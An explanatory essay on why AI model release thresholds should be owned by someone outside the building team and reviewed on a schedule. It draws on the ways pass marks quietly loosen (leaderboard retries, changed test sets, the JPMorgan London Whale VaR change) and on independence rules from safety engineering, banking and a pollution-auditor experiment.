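# Independent, Scheduled Review of the Thresholds an AI Model Must Pass Before Release

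## What a promotion threshold is and who usually sets it

AI developers usually make a newly trained model available in stages, first to the researchers who made it, then perhaps to the rest of the company, then to customers. Each move to a stage with wider use or fewer restrictions is a *promotion*. A *promotion threshold* is the complete written rule that a model must satisfy for one promotion. It specifies what the developer measures, on which test, by what procedure, and what result the model needs. The *gate* is the point in the release process where a person or software applies that rule and either promotes the model or holds it back.

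The people who train the model usually write the rule too. Here, the *building team* means these people and the managers whose goals depend on the release. Independent, scheduled review gives control of the rule to someone outside that team, who re-examines it on dates fixed in advance.

### From training run to public release

An ordinary company, such as an online shop that wants a model to flag fraudulent payments, will probably keep a model registry. This is a catalogue of every version of the model with its test results and current status. Databricks, which sells a platform for this kind of work, describes a typical path in three stages. In development, data scientists train candidates and compare them. In staging, engineers test the code that trains and serves the model. In production, a pipeline trains the model on live company data, scores it on data held back from training, registers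 the new version and runs a series of validation checks. If a check fails, the process ends. A version that passes is labelled the "Challenger" and is compared with the model already in service, the "Champion", which it replaces if it does better.

A promotion gate can be a single field, as in the model registry that Amazon's cloud business sells. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that, with Amazon's standard templates, changing a version from "pending" to "approved" starts deployment, and changing it from "pending" to "rejected" does nothing. Changing it from "rejected" to "approved" also starts deployment, so anyone with permission to edit the field can deploy a model that a colleague rejected. MLflow's *Model registry & deployment* advertises a record of who approved each move and when, which makes such a reversal visible afterwards.

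Promotion can also happen in stages. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers and found that teams release a change to a small fraction of users, then to larger fractions, and evaluate it at every step. Each expansion is a promotion with its own gate, whether or not anyone has written a rule for it.

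Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, follow a similar sequence with higher stakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. For internal deployment, when staff use the model in their work, the company tests its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and monitors its behaviour closely. For external deployment, the company adds protection against misuse by the public.

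*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that third-party evaluators have mainly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, the last of these gates, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode that shows why the earlier gate matters. The company gave some staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, strengthened the safeguards and restored limited access.

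Some developers have begun to place gates before or during training. These work like promotion thresholds, although passing one doesn't give anyone wider use of a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward. For its next model, Anthropic put off pretraining, the initial phase of training, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security first, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

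A gate can be just a waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that nobody may use a new model internally, except to test its safety, until a set number of days after the developer has filed a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. It suggests starting with ten days. Such a rule avoids disputes over scores, but someone must still judge whether a model is capable enough for the rule to apply.

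### The parts of a promotion threshold

A threshold has six parts, though people tend to use the word for only one of them, the number, called the *cut-off*. The table lists all six, with two invented examples.

| Part | Fraud model entering production | Frontier model before public release |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of fraudulent payments caught | How much the model helps a novice with a dangerous biological task |
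| Test set | 10,000 labelled payments from the last quarter | Expert-written problems and a trial with volunteers |
| Measuring procedure | One run, with false alarms held to 1% of payments | Number of attempts, tools allowed, effort spent drawing out the model's full ability |
| Cut-off | 90% | Novices with the model complete twice as many steps as novices without it |
| Decision rule | Every check must pass | At or above the cut-off, release requires a listed set of safeguards |
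| After a fail | The old model stays in service | Release waits until the safeguards work |

None of these parts means much without the others. A 90 percent cut-off is strict on a hard test set and lax on an easy one. The choice of measure can also determine whether a model passes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, distinguishes outcome measures, such as whether the system completed its task, from process measures, such as how often it broke a constraint along the way. A system that completes its task by breaking a constraint can do well on an outcome measure and badly on a process measure.

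The decision rule gets less attention than it deserves, since it can change the outcome even when the measures, test sets and cut-offs stay the same. Suppose a model scores 95, 95 and 78 on three tests, each with a cut-off of 85. If the model must pass every test, it fails. If only its average must reach 85, it passes with just over 89.

A rule also needs a stated consequence, but practice varies even among companies that publish their rules. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published safety frameworks. In these policies, developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities require. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting deployment in nine.

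In less prominent projects, much of the rule may never be written down. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sorts citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform. They used 43 project documents and six interviews, covering 15 months of work, to reconstruct 95 requirements and criteria. The project had formalised only 40% of them. People accepted the model's results based on a mixture of technical metrics, expert judgment and political assessment, with no shared threshold. This is a single case, and the first author worked on the team, which gave unusual access but may have biased the findings. Still, a company in that position would have to write down its threshold before an independent reviewer had much to review.

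### Quality floors and capability thresholds

The fraud model's rule is a *quality floor*, meaning that the company promotes the model when its score *S* is at or above a cut-off *c*. Loosening means any change that makes promotion easier for the same model. The simplest way to loosen a quality floor is to lower *c*, for instance from 90 to 87.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer may promote a model if its measured capability is below the threshold, or if the safeguards in place meet the required standard. Raising the threshold loosens this rule, because more models then fall below it. Weakening the required standard also loosens the rule, even if the threshold stays the same.

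Raising a threshold can therefore loosen a safety policy, even though "raising the bar" usually means making something stricter. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, which METR excerpts, had two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model reached "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and the company then had to have safeguards in place before deployment. It reached "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a developer required deployment safeguards only at the Critical level instead of at High, the announcement might well sound stricter, but models able to help novices could be released without those safeguards. Readers have to check whether each edit tightens or loosens the requirements, and edits can be frequent. Anthropic (2026) lists three versions of its framework that took effect between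 late April and early July of that year.

A capability threshold also reverses the incentive to test well. With a quality floor, a half-hearted test tends to hurt the model's chances, so the building team has a strong reason to get the best out of the model. But when the threshold is for capability, a half-hearted test produces a low *D*, which is a pass. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation.

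### Why the building team writes the first threshold

The team that develops a model usually sets its threshold, mostly because nobody else can. The team knows what kinds of error the model makes, which tests have become too easy, and what score is within reach. In the workflow that Databricks describes, the production pipeline evaluates each model with metrics that the data scientists specified during development. The Brazilian team had even less choice. Its government clients supplied broad goals, and the team itself had proposed the AI work. Most requirements emerged from experiments after modelling had begun, so an outsider asked to set the pass rule at the start would have had to guess. The central requirement, the list of themes, came from a government vocabulary that the team had first used for comparison.

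California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, likewise leaves companies to design their own risk practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law does this because companies hold much of the technical expertise. The law also gives the government powers to verify what the companies claim. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the thresholds companies have set so far as ad hoc and thinly justified, and notes that companies often rely on proprietary internal tests that third parties cannot check.

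Expertise is a good reason for the building team to draft the rule, but a weaker reason for it to keep control of the rule afterwards, because a deadline can give the team a reason to change it. If the fraud model scores 88 against a cut-off of 90, ten days before a launch that the sales department has already promised to customers, there is no time for the three weeks of retraining. The team could ask for a *waiver*, which is permission to promote a model that has not met its threshold, but that would put the failure on record. It could instead reconsider the cut-off, since lowering it to 88 would let the model pass without a waiver.

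A team looking for a reason to lower a threshold will usually find one. The threshold may have been a guess made eight months earlier, and the test set may contain a type of fraud that no longer occurs. The argument for lowering it to 87 might even be correct, but nobody would have looked for it if the model had scored 93. A team that re-examines its thresholds only when a model is failing will find the ones that are too strict and leave alone the ones that are too lenient. Over many releases, these corrections make the thresholds more lenient overall, even if everyone involved is honest.

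Competition adds pressure from outside the team. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company loosens the conditions that trigger its safeguards, or makes them harder to verify, its rivals feel pressure to do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that commercial rivalry can drive a race to the bottom, though its larger claim is that companies can also push one another to improve. Both arguments rest on incentives rather than counts of cases. Companies also control the evidence, which makes the problem worse. Anthropic publishes model reports that run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in an earlier essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

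### Four roles and a proposal in two parts

Every gate involves four jobs. The builder trains the model and is responsible for delivering it. The threshold owner has the authority to set or change the promotion threshold. The reviewer examines whether the threshold is still a good one and may only be able to recommend a change. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, including whether to grant a waiver.

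One person can hold several of these jobs without anyone having planned it. AWS's *Register a model version in the SageMaker AI model registry* describes a user who builds a model and hands it to a data scientist or an operations team for evaluation. This review is partly independent, but the evaluator compares the model with their own requirements and then sets its status to approved or rejected, and so acts as threshold owner, reviewer and release decider at once. In the Databricks workflow, data scientists typically cannot change anything in the production environment, which belongs to the engineers, but their metrics go into production with the code. The building team therefore doesn't control the production system but still sets the standard. Unless the company adds a manual approval step, the process runs automatically, so whoever sets the threshold decides in advance which models are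 released.

The proposal moves the threshold owner outside the team that builds the model. Banks have long used a similar division when validating their models. The builders can still draft the rule, supply evidence and argue for a change, but they cannot make the change themselves. This is meant to prevent a team from loosening a rule that its own model is about to fail.

Second, the owner re-examines every promotion threshold on a fixed schedule, regardless of which models are due for release. This is meant to prevent the one-sided correction that comes from reviewing thresholds only when a model fails them, and to catch thresholds that have gone stale because every model now passes them easily. Outside ownership and scheduled review are each weak without the other. An outside owner who acts only on request will hear from the building team when a model is in trouble, and builders who run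 the scheduled reviews themselves will have regular opportunities to loosen the thresholds.

A threshold's owner who is outside the team knows the model less well and may defend a bad test because it is the official one. A review schedule can also be too slow. When OpenAI's staff found failures that the tests had missed, the company needed new evaluations at once, and waiting for the next review date would have left a faulty gate in force. Any workable version of the proposal has to let someone tighten a threshold between reviews.

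## How a pass mark gets easier without an announced change

A lowered cut-off is the easiest kind of loosening to spot, because two dated copies of the rule will show different numbers. But if the cut-off sits in a settings file maintained by the team building the model, an engineer can change 0.90 to 0.87 on the morning of the evaluation, and the release record will show an ordinary pass. Nobody will find out unless they compare the file with an earlier version.

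A pass mark can also become easier to meet while the number stays the same. A team can change the test items, run the test differently, repeat it until the model passes, compare the model only with its predecessor, interpret vague wording leniently, or put the model through a release check meant for something else. People who do these things may not think they are changing the rule.

### Changing the test items

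Suppose a customer-service model must answer 90% of 200 test questions correctly, but it gets 174 right (87%). If the team removes seven of the 26 questions that the model missed, the score becomes 174 out of 193, or 90.2%, and the model passes. The team could instead replace 20 questions that the model gets right half the time with 20 that it gets right 95% of the time, which would raise the expected score by nine correct answers, to 91.5%.

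Each removal may be justified, because test sets do contain wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions. But if the team checks only the 26 misses, it won't find the questions where the model's wrong answer matched a wrong key.

### Changing how the test is run

If the team lets the fraud model described earlier raise false alarms on 2% of payments instead of 1%, it can flag more payments and will catch more fraud. Its score might rise from 88 to 91, even though the test set and the cut-off stay the same.

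The test set-up can greatly affect a benchmark score. Reiter (2025) describes a dispute over SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software faults. Alejandro Cuadron ran the test on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. According to Reiter, OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but that made comparison with other systems meaningless. The same problem arises at a gate if the cut-off and the score come from different set-ups. With a capability threshold, a team can make promotion easier by giving the model fewer attempts, less time or no tools.

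### The London Whale

The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) documents how the bank changed a measuring procedure and what followed. The bank's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of its surplus deposits. In 2012 the office lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of derivatives whose value depended on the risk that companies would default. The trades were so large that the press wrote of a "London Whale".

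The office had to keep its value-at-risk, or VaR, under a limit. VaR estimates how much a portfolio might lose in one day in ordinary markets. With the version used here, the bank expected its loss to exceed the estimate on about five trading days in a hundred. The limit worked as a cut-off, with low scores passing.

The office's limit was $95 million and the whole bank's was $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the portfolio pushed both figures over their limits, and the bank stayed over for four days. A week later the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month, a step that resembled a waiver. They had been told in the request for the increase that a new VaR model was awaiting approval and would cut the office's figure by 44%.

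The new model came from the office whose risk it would measure. The office's head of credit trading had asked for it, and the analyst who built it worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model before. The Model Review Group, in the bank's risk division, found mathematical and operational problems but approved the model on 30 January anyway, with a list of fixes that nobody completed. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time it did only limited testing against past data. A task force at the bank, whose January 2013 report the subcommittee quotes, found some evidence that the group had hurried because of pressure from the office.

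For 27 January, the first day the new model applied, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one $66 million. The office's limit stayed at $95 million. At that ratio, $95 million on the new model corresponded to about $190 million on the old one, so the bank had doubled the permitted risk without changing the number. The bank told the subcommittee that someone had recommended a lower limit of $70 million, but it was not adopted. Even that limit would have corresponded to about $140 million on the old model.

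The traders used the extra room, and the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. The office recorded no further breach under the new model, though under the old one it would have been over its limit continuously from the middle of January.

Part of the fall in VaR came from a wrong formula in the spreadsheets where the analyst entered data by hand. The formula calculated a relative change by dividing the difference between two rates by their sum instead of their average, according to a passage of the bank's report that Green (2013) reproduces. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved the result. The bank withdrew the model in May and went back to the old one.

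The bank sent its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, routine notices about the new model, and the regulator asked no questions. Investors heard nothing about it until May. A news story reproduced by Better Markets reports that the bank's former finance chief later defended not telling them sooner, describing the model to the securities regulator as an "interim change" that the bank had reversed before its quarterly filing. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) conceded that the office's judgment, execution and escalation had been poor.

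### Retrying until a pass

A test covers only a sample of the tasks a model will face, so the score depends partly on luck. A model slightly below the standard will sometimes pass, and a team that can repeat the test has more chances to pass.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 87%. The gate draws 200 items at random and requires at least 180 correct answers. If the items are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of a pass:

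P(pass) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.87^k × 0.13^(200 − k), summed from k = 180 to k = 200

Here *k* is the number of correct answers, and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items the model gets right. The sum is 0.1215, so the model passes about 12% of the time. If the team makes *m* attempts, each with newly drawn items, and counts only the best, the model passes unless every attempt fails, so its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − 0.1215)^m.

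| Independent attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 22.8% |
| 5 | 47.7% |
| 10 | 72.6% |
| 20 | 92.5% |

The model is no better after twenty attempts than it was before the first. To make passing within five attempts no easier than passing in one, the threshold owner would have to raise the cut-off from 180 correct answers to 184, or 92%. The owner can do this only if they know how many attempts the team made.

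These figures change if the team reuses the same 200 items. A model that always gives the same answers will always get the same score, so retrying leaves its chance of passing at 12.2%. If its answers vary, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is between 12.2% and 47.7%, averaged over all the test sets the team might have drawn. The chance on a particular test set may be quite different. For example, a model might always solve 160 of the items and have a 35% chance on each of the other 40. Its average score would still be 87%, but it would pass 3.6% of the time on one attempt and 16.9% of the time on the best of five.

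All this assumes that the model stays the same between attempts. If the team can see which items the model missed and then retrains it, reusing the test is much more dangerous than the table shows. A model that scored 174 needs only six more correct answers to pass, and the team can get them by training it on six of the missed items or close copies, with little effect on how it handles anything else. This is one reason to keep test items away from the people who train the model.

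### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Developers have had a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. The press and the industry give the rankings great weight, although the leaderboard isn't a promotion gate.

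*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests. It found that the operators let some developers test several unnamed variants privately and then publish a score for only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 if the vision leaderboard is included. Google tested ten, and no academic laboratory tested any. According to the paper's conference abstract, one developer tested 27 private variants and then published a model that took second place.

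Singh and colleagues show that the best of several scores is biased upwards. Each variant's measured score is its true strength plus some random error, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring variant tends to get a good model whose error also raised its score. To test this, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

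The size of the effect is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. By LMArena's analysis, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with an 11-point advantage would win about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model, and one with a 100-point advantage would win about 64%.

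LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer who chooses the best of several results gains from differences within those margins. LMArena argued that private testing helps developers find better models, which is partly right, since variants differ and some of the gain is real. It denied favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and they disclosed this.

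Even by LMArena's figures, private retries raise a score at first. New votes can later correct a leaderboard, but at a promotion gate the company decides based on the lucky score, and the model is already in use by the time better evidence is available.

A model's score on the Arena also depends on which models it beats. Singh and colleagues found that the operators had, without notice, stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. The researchers argue that this made the rankings less reliable. A company that scores each new model against a set of older ones could similarly loosen its threshold by dropping the strongest models from the set.

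### Comparing only with the last release

Some gates have no fixed standard and require only that the new model be about as good as the one it replaces. Teams usually allow a small loss, perhaps because the new model is cheaper or faster. If each model may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, a company that starts with a 95% model can be running an 87% model after eight releases. Every release has passed, but customers now see 13 errors in a hundred instead of five. A fixed floor of 90% would have stopped the sixth release, at 89%.

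Random error can speed up the decline. If the old and new models each take a separate 200-item test and the true rate has dropped from 95% to 92%, the new model will still score no more than one point below the old one about 24% of the time.

Dangerous capabilities can drift upwards through a series of small increases. If a developer skips the full set of tests whenever a model is only slightly more capable than the last one, its models can end up well past the level at which the tests were meant to apply.

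### Vague wording and lighter gates

A rule that requires 90% "on recent fraud" lets the team decide what counts as recent. If the model scores 88% on the last quarter's payments and 91% on the last month's, the team can use the last month's and pass the model without changing the written rule.

Meta's Llama 4 release led to an argument of this kind. Meta had entered a version on Chatbot Arena that was customised to appeal to human voters and differed from the one the public could download. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta's "interpretation of our policy" was not what they expected of developers, and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They promised to tighten the policy. By April 2026, the company, now called Arena, required developers who wanted a score for an early-access model to confirm in writing that it was identical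 to the one they would release.

LMArena's rule on private testing has become stricter but vaguer. Under an earlier version of its *Leaderboard Policy*, a score was labeled provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, until 2,000 new votes had arrived. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators began in September 2025 to label the score of any model that a developer had first tested anonymously. The label now stays until "enough" new votes have arrived, but the 2026 policy doesn't specify a number.

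A team can also leave the threshold alone and change how it classifies the release. Many companies have a full gate for new models and a lighter one for minor updates. A team that retrains a model from scratch but keeps its name may be able to call the result an update. It can also try to avoid the full gate by describing a release to 50,000 customers as a pilot.

JPMorgan used different formulas for two groups of positions to calculate how much capital it had to hold, and regulators gave banks some leeway over which positions went in each group. In March 2012, an analyst at the bank similarly proposed dividing the positions in whatever way produced the lowest total, and called the division "a matter of labeling". A colleague phoned to advise against putting such things in email. One of the formulas had recently indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk manager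 in the office had said that the numbers looked like "garbage", but the portfolio's actual loss was very close to that estimate.

### Honest corrections

Tests are sometimes wrong and need correcting. In September 2026, Arena changed how it scores "steerability", which had measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, while a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. The new method counts every turn that Arena can judge. Arena noted that the newest models need fewer corrections, so the change was likely to help them, but the old measure was plainly faulty.

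There was also a respectable argument for JPMorgan's new model. Its designer told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that losses should have exceeded the old VaR figure on at least five days in a hundred, but had not done so once in the previous year. If trading days were independent, an accurate model would have about a three-in-a-million chance of producing such a year. Work on the new model had also begun months before the limit was breached. However, in December 2011 the head of credit trading had sent a plan to cut $13 billion from the figure that determined the bank's capital requirement, with $7 billion of the cut coming from changes to models. The Subcommittee accepted that seeking a more accurate model and seeking a lower capital requirement did not necessarily conflict, because the bank's staff believed that the old models overstated the risk.

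An outsider usually sees the same sequence in both cases. A model fails, someone makes a technical argument against the test, the test changes and the model passes. The cases differ in whether the team would have made the same argument if the model had passed the original test, which nobody can observe. The team may not know either, because people easily believe a test is wrong when they need it to be.

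A reported fault in a test is more credible if someone raised it before the model took the test than if someone discovered it the day after the model failed. A correction is also more credible if the team checked the items that the model got right and rescored older models by the new method. Arena promised to publish recalculated scores after its September change, and again in October when it replaced a measure of how well models recover from command errors. It warned that many models had shifted. In July, by contrast, it restricted one model's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast since the start of that month. It gave no reason in its log entry, though it may well have had a good one.

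When the measuring procedure changes, the cut-off usually has to change with it. JPMorgan had figures from both models for 27 January, and one was twice the other. It could have run both models on the same portfolio and reset the limit to match, without deciding whether its analyst was honest.

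## Who should own the threshold: degrees of independence from the building team

JPMorgan's Model Review Group was separate from the Chief Investment Office, yet it approved the office's faulty value-at-risk model. So a company that puts the threshold owner outside the team building the model still has to decide how independent the owner should be and what the owner should control. Safety equipment engineers have had rules about this since at least the 1990s.

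### Another person, department or organisation

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as the controls that shut down an overheating chemical reactor. An assessor has to judge the system before anyone is exposed to the hazard. In a draft of the standard, IEC (1997) recommended how independent the assessor should be, depending on the harm a failure could cause.

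| Typical result if the safety system fails | Familiar design | New or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

The right-hand column tends to apply when the designers have little experience with similar systems, or when the design or technology is unusually new or complex. A company that chooses a less independent assessor than the table recommends should write down its reasons. According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a summary by a company that sells such assessments, the 2010 edition keeps the same pattern but makes the recommended levels required minimums.

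By analogy, an engineer from another team could own the threshold for the online shop's fraud model, because a failure would injure nobody. A frontier model that might help a novice make a biological weapon belongs in the bottom row. Even if its developer argued for the row above, the model's novelty and complexity would still be reasons to choose an independent organisation. This is one argument for legally required audits. The analogy is loose because engineers can usually list the ways a shutdown system might fail, but nobody can yet do that for a frontier model.

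IEC allows a large firm to use one of its own units as an independent organisation, provided that its management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. A small firm may have to hire an outside organisation even to find one independent person.

An assessor who only checks a system against its requirements won't notice if the requirements are too weak. The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011) therefore has the assessor judge both whether the safety requirements are adequate for the planned use and whether the system meets them. Since a model can easily pass an inadequate test, a threshold owner needs the same broad remit.

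### Tools, managers and money

A reviewer can have a different employer from the building team and still depend on it. IEEE 1012 is an engineering standard for verification and validation, the work of checking that software meets its specification and suits its users. In it, IEEE (2005) divides independence into three kinds:

- Technical independence means that the reviewers did not help develop the software, form their own understanding of the problem and generally use their own test tools.
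- Managerial independence means that they answer to a separate organisation and choose what to test, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and to the programme's managers at the same time, without asking the developers' permission.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls their budget.

These three categories are still in use. Malaysia's government digital department, JDN, cites them from the standard's 2012 edition and says reviewers should be independent "both in reality and perceptions".

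A threshold owner can have one kind of independence without the others. Suppose the owner of the fraud model's threshold reports to the finance director, but the building team owns the only software that can run the test. The owner has managerial independence and can hold the cut-off at 90%, but the team can still raise the score by allowing more false alarms. Financial independence matters most with a capability threshold, because testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of computing time. If the building team controls that budget, it can pay for a test too small to find the dangerous capability, and the model will pass.

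IEEE describes five common arrangements. In the strictest, called classical, the reviewers belong to a separate organisation and have all three kinds of independence. Regulations and standards generally require this when a software failure could kill people. At the other extreme, embedded reviewers work beside the developers and mostly check that the developers follow procedure. If an AI company's testing team sits in the same division as its model builders, the arrangement is close to what IEEE calls internal, which compromises all three kinds of independence. Reviewers may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, colleagues may press them to go easy, and managers may take their budget when the project runs late. The advantage is that the reviewers already know the system.

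### The three lines in banking

Banks have applied similar ideas to the statistical models they use to price loans and measure risk. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, guided this practice for fifteen years. The business unit owns the model and is responsible for its use and performance. Risk-control staff arrange an independent validation and can restrict how the business uses the model. Internal auditors check whether owners and validators do their jobs, without repeating the validation. An auditor who has helped to validate models should not assess the overall system. Bankers call this the three lines of defence, a label that Osterrieder (2025) applies to SR 11-7 in his course notes.

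The Federal Reserve and OCC expect banks to subject their models to *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. They say this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives if they work apart from the developers and the bank pays them for the quality of their criticism. They must be able to follow the mathematics and understand the business. Their influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers, and a bank can show it with examples of models it changed because of their findings.

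JPMorgan's case shows why all three are necessary. Its Model Review Group approved the new VaR model in January 2012, almost ten months after SR 11-7 was issued. The group was competent enough to find the model's problems, but the bank's own task force found some evidence that it had hurried under pressure from the Chief Investment Office, and nobody completed the fixes on the group's list. The regulators had advised banks to forbid or tightly restrict the use of a seriously deficient model until they had fixed it.

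On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It keeps effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to force changes. It adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) concludes that the agencies have de-emphasised independence, noting that they dropped the detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. It suggests that banks revisit internal policies built on those expectations.

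The agencies changed their position on independence itself less than this might suggest. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC had already written that independence was "not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. They also let developers do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. The 2026 guidance still gives misaligned incentives between developers and validators as an example of a conflict of interest.

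The guidance now has less force, though. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, but they keep their power to act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion by Orrick's account. They also exclude generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are left to govern these under their general risk practices. An AI developer can still borrow the idea of effective challenge, but current US guidance doesn't apply it to large language models.

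The agencies are right that a separate department can do poor work, as JPMorgan's did. But an outsider can check reporting lines and pay rules in an afternoon, before anything has gone wrong, whereas checking rigour requires an expert to redo some of the review. A company that drops the structural rules and relies on rigour alone will often have to judge its own rigour, perhaps with a launch approaching.

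Britain has kept more of the structure. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises large British banks. Under its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), the PRA expects validators to operate independently of a model's developers and owners. Banks that use their own models to calculate their required capital should show this independence through separate reporting lines. Validators recommend whether to approve a model, a designated authority decides, and the validators can take their concerns to the board. The principles do not exclude generative AI.

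The PRA also comes close to naming a threshold owner. It wants each bank's board to decide how much model risk to accept, including "thresholds for acceptable model performance and tolerance for errors". Developers outline the tests for monitoring a model in use, and the model's owner must make sure someone monitors it against the board's limits. A board can hardly choose the cut-off for every fraud model, so it would presumably approve general limits and delegate the rest, but developers would still work within limits that someone else has set.

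### An experiment with pollution auditors

Engineering standards and bank guidance draw mainly on professional experience. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports stronger evidence from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got work and how they were paid.

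Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who had to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state also set strict rules for auditors. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. Plants in the study that reported a payment had spent about 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

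The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supports impact evaluations, 233 of them entered the new system and the rest kept the old one. Duflo and colleagues made four changes for the first group. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency then made unannounced visits to repeat some measurements. The auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of such a *back-check*. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

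Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less likely to do so. Auditors who worked in both systems at once also reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

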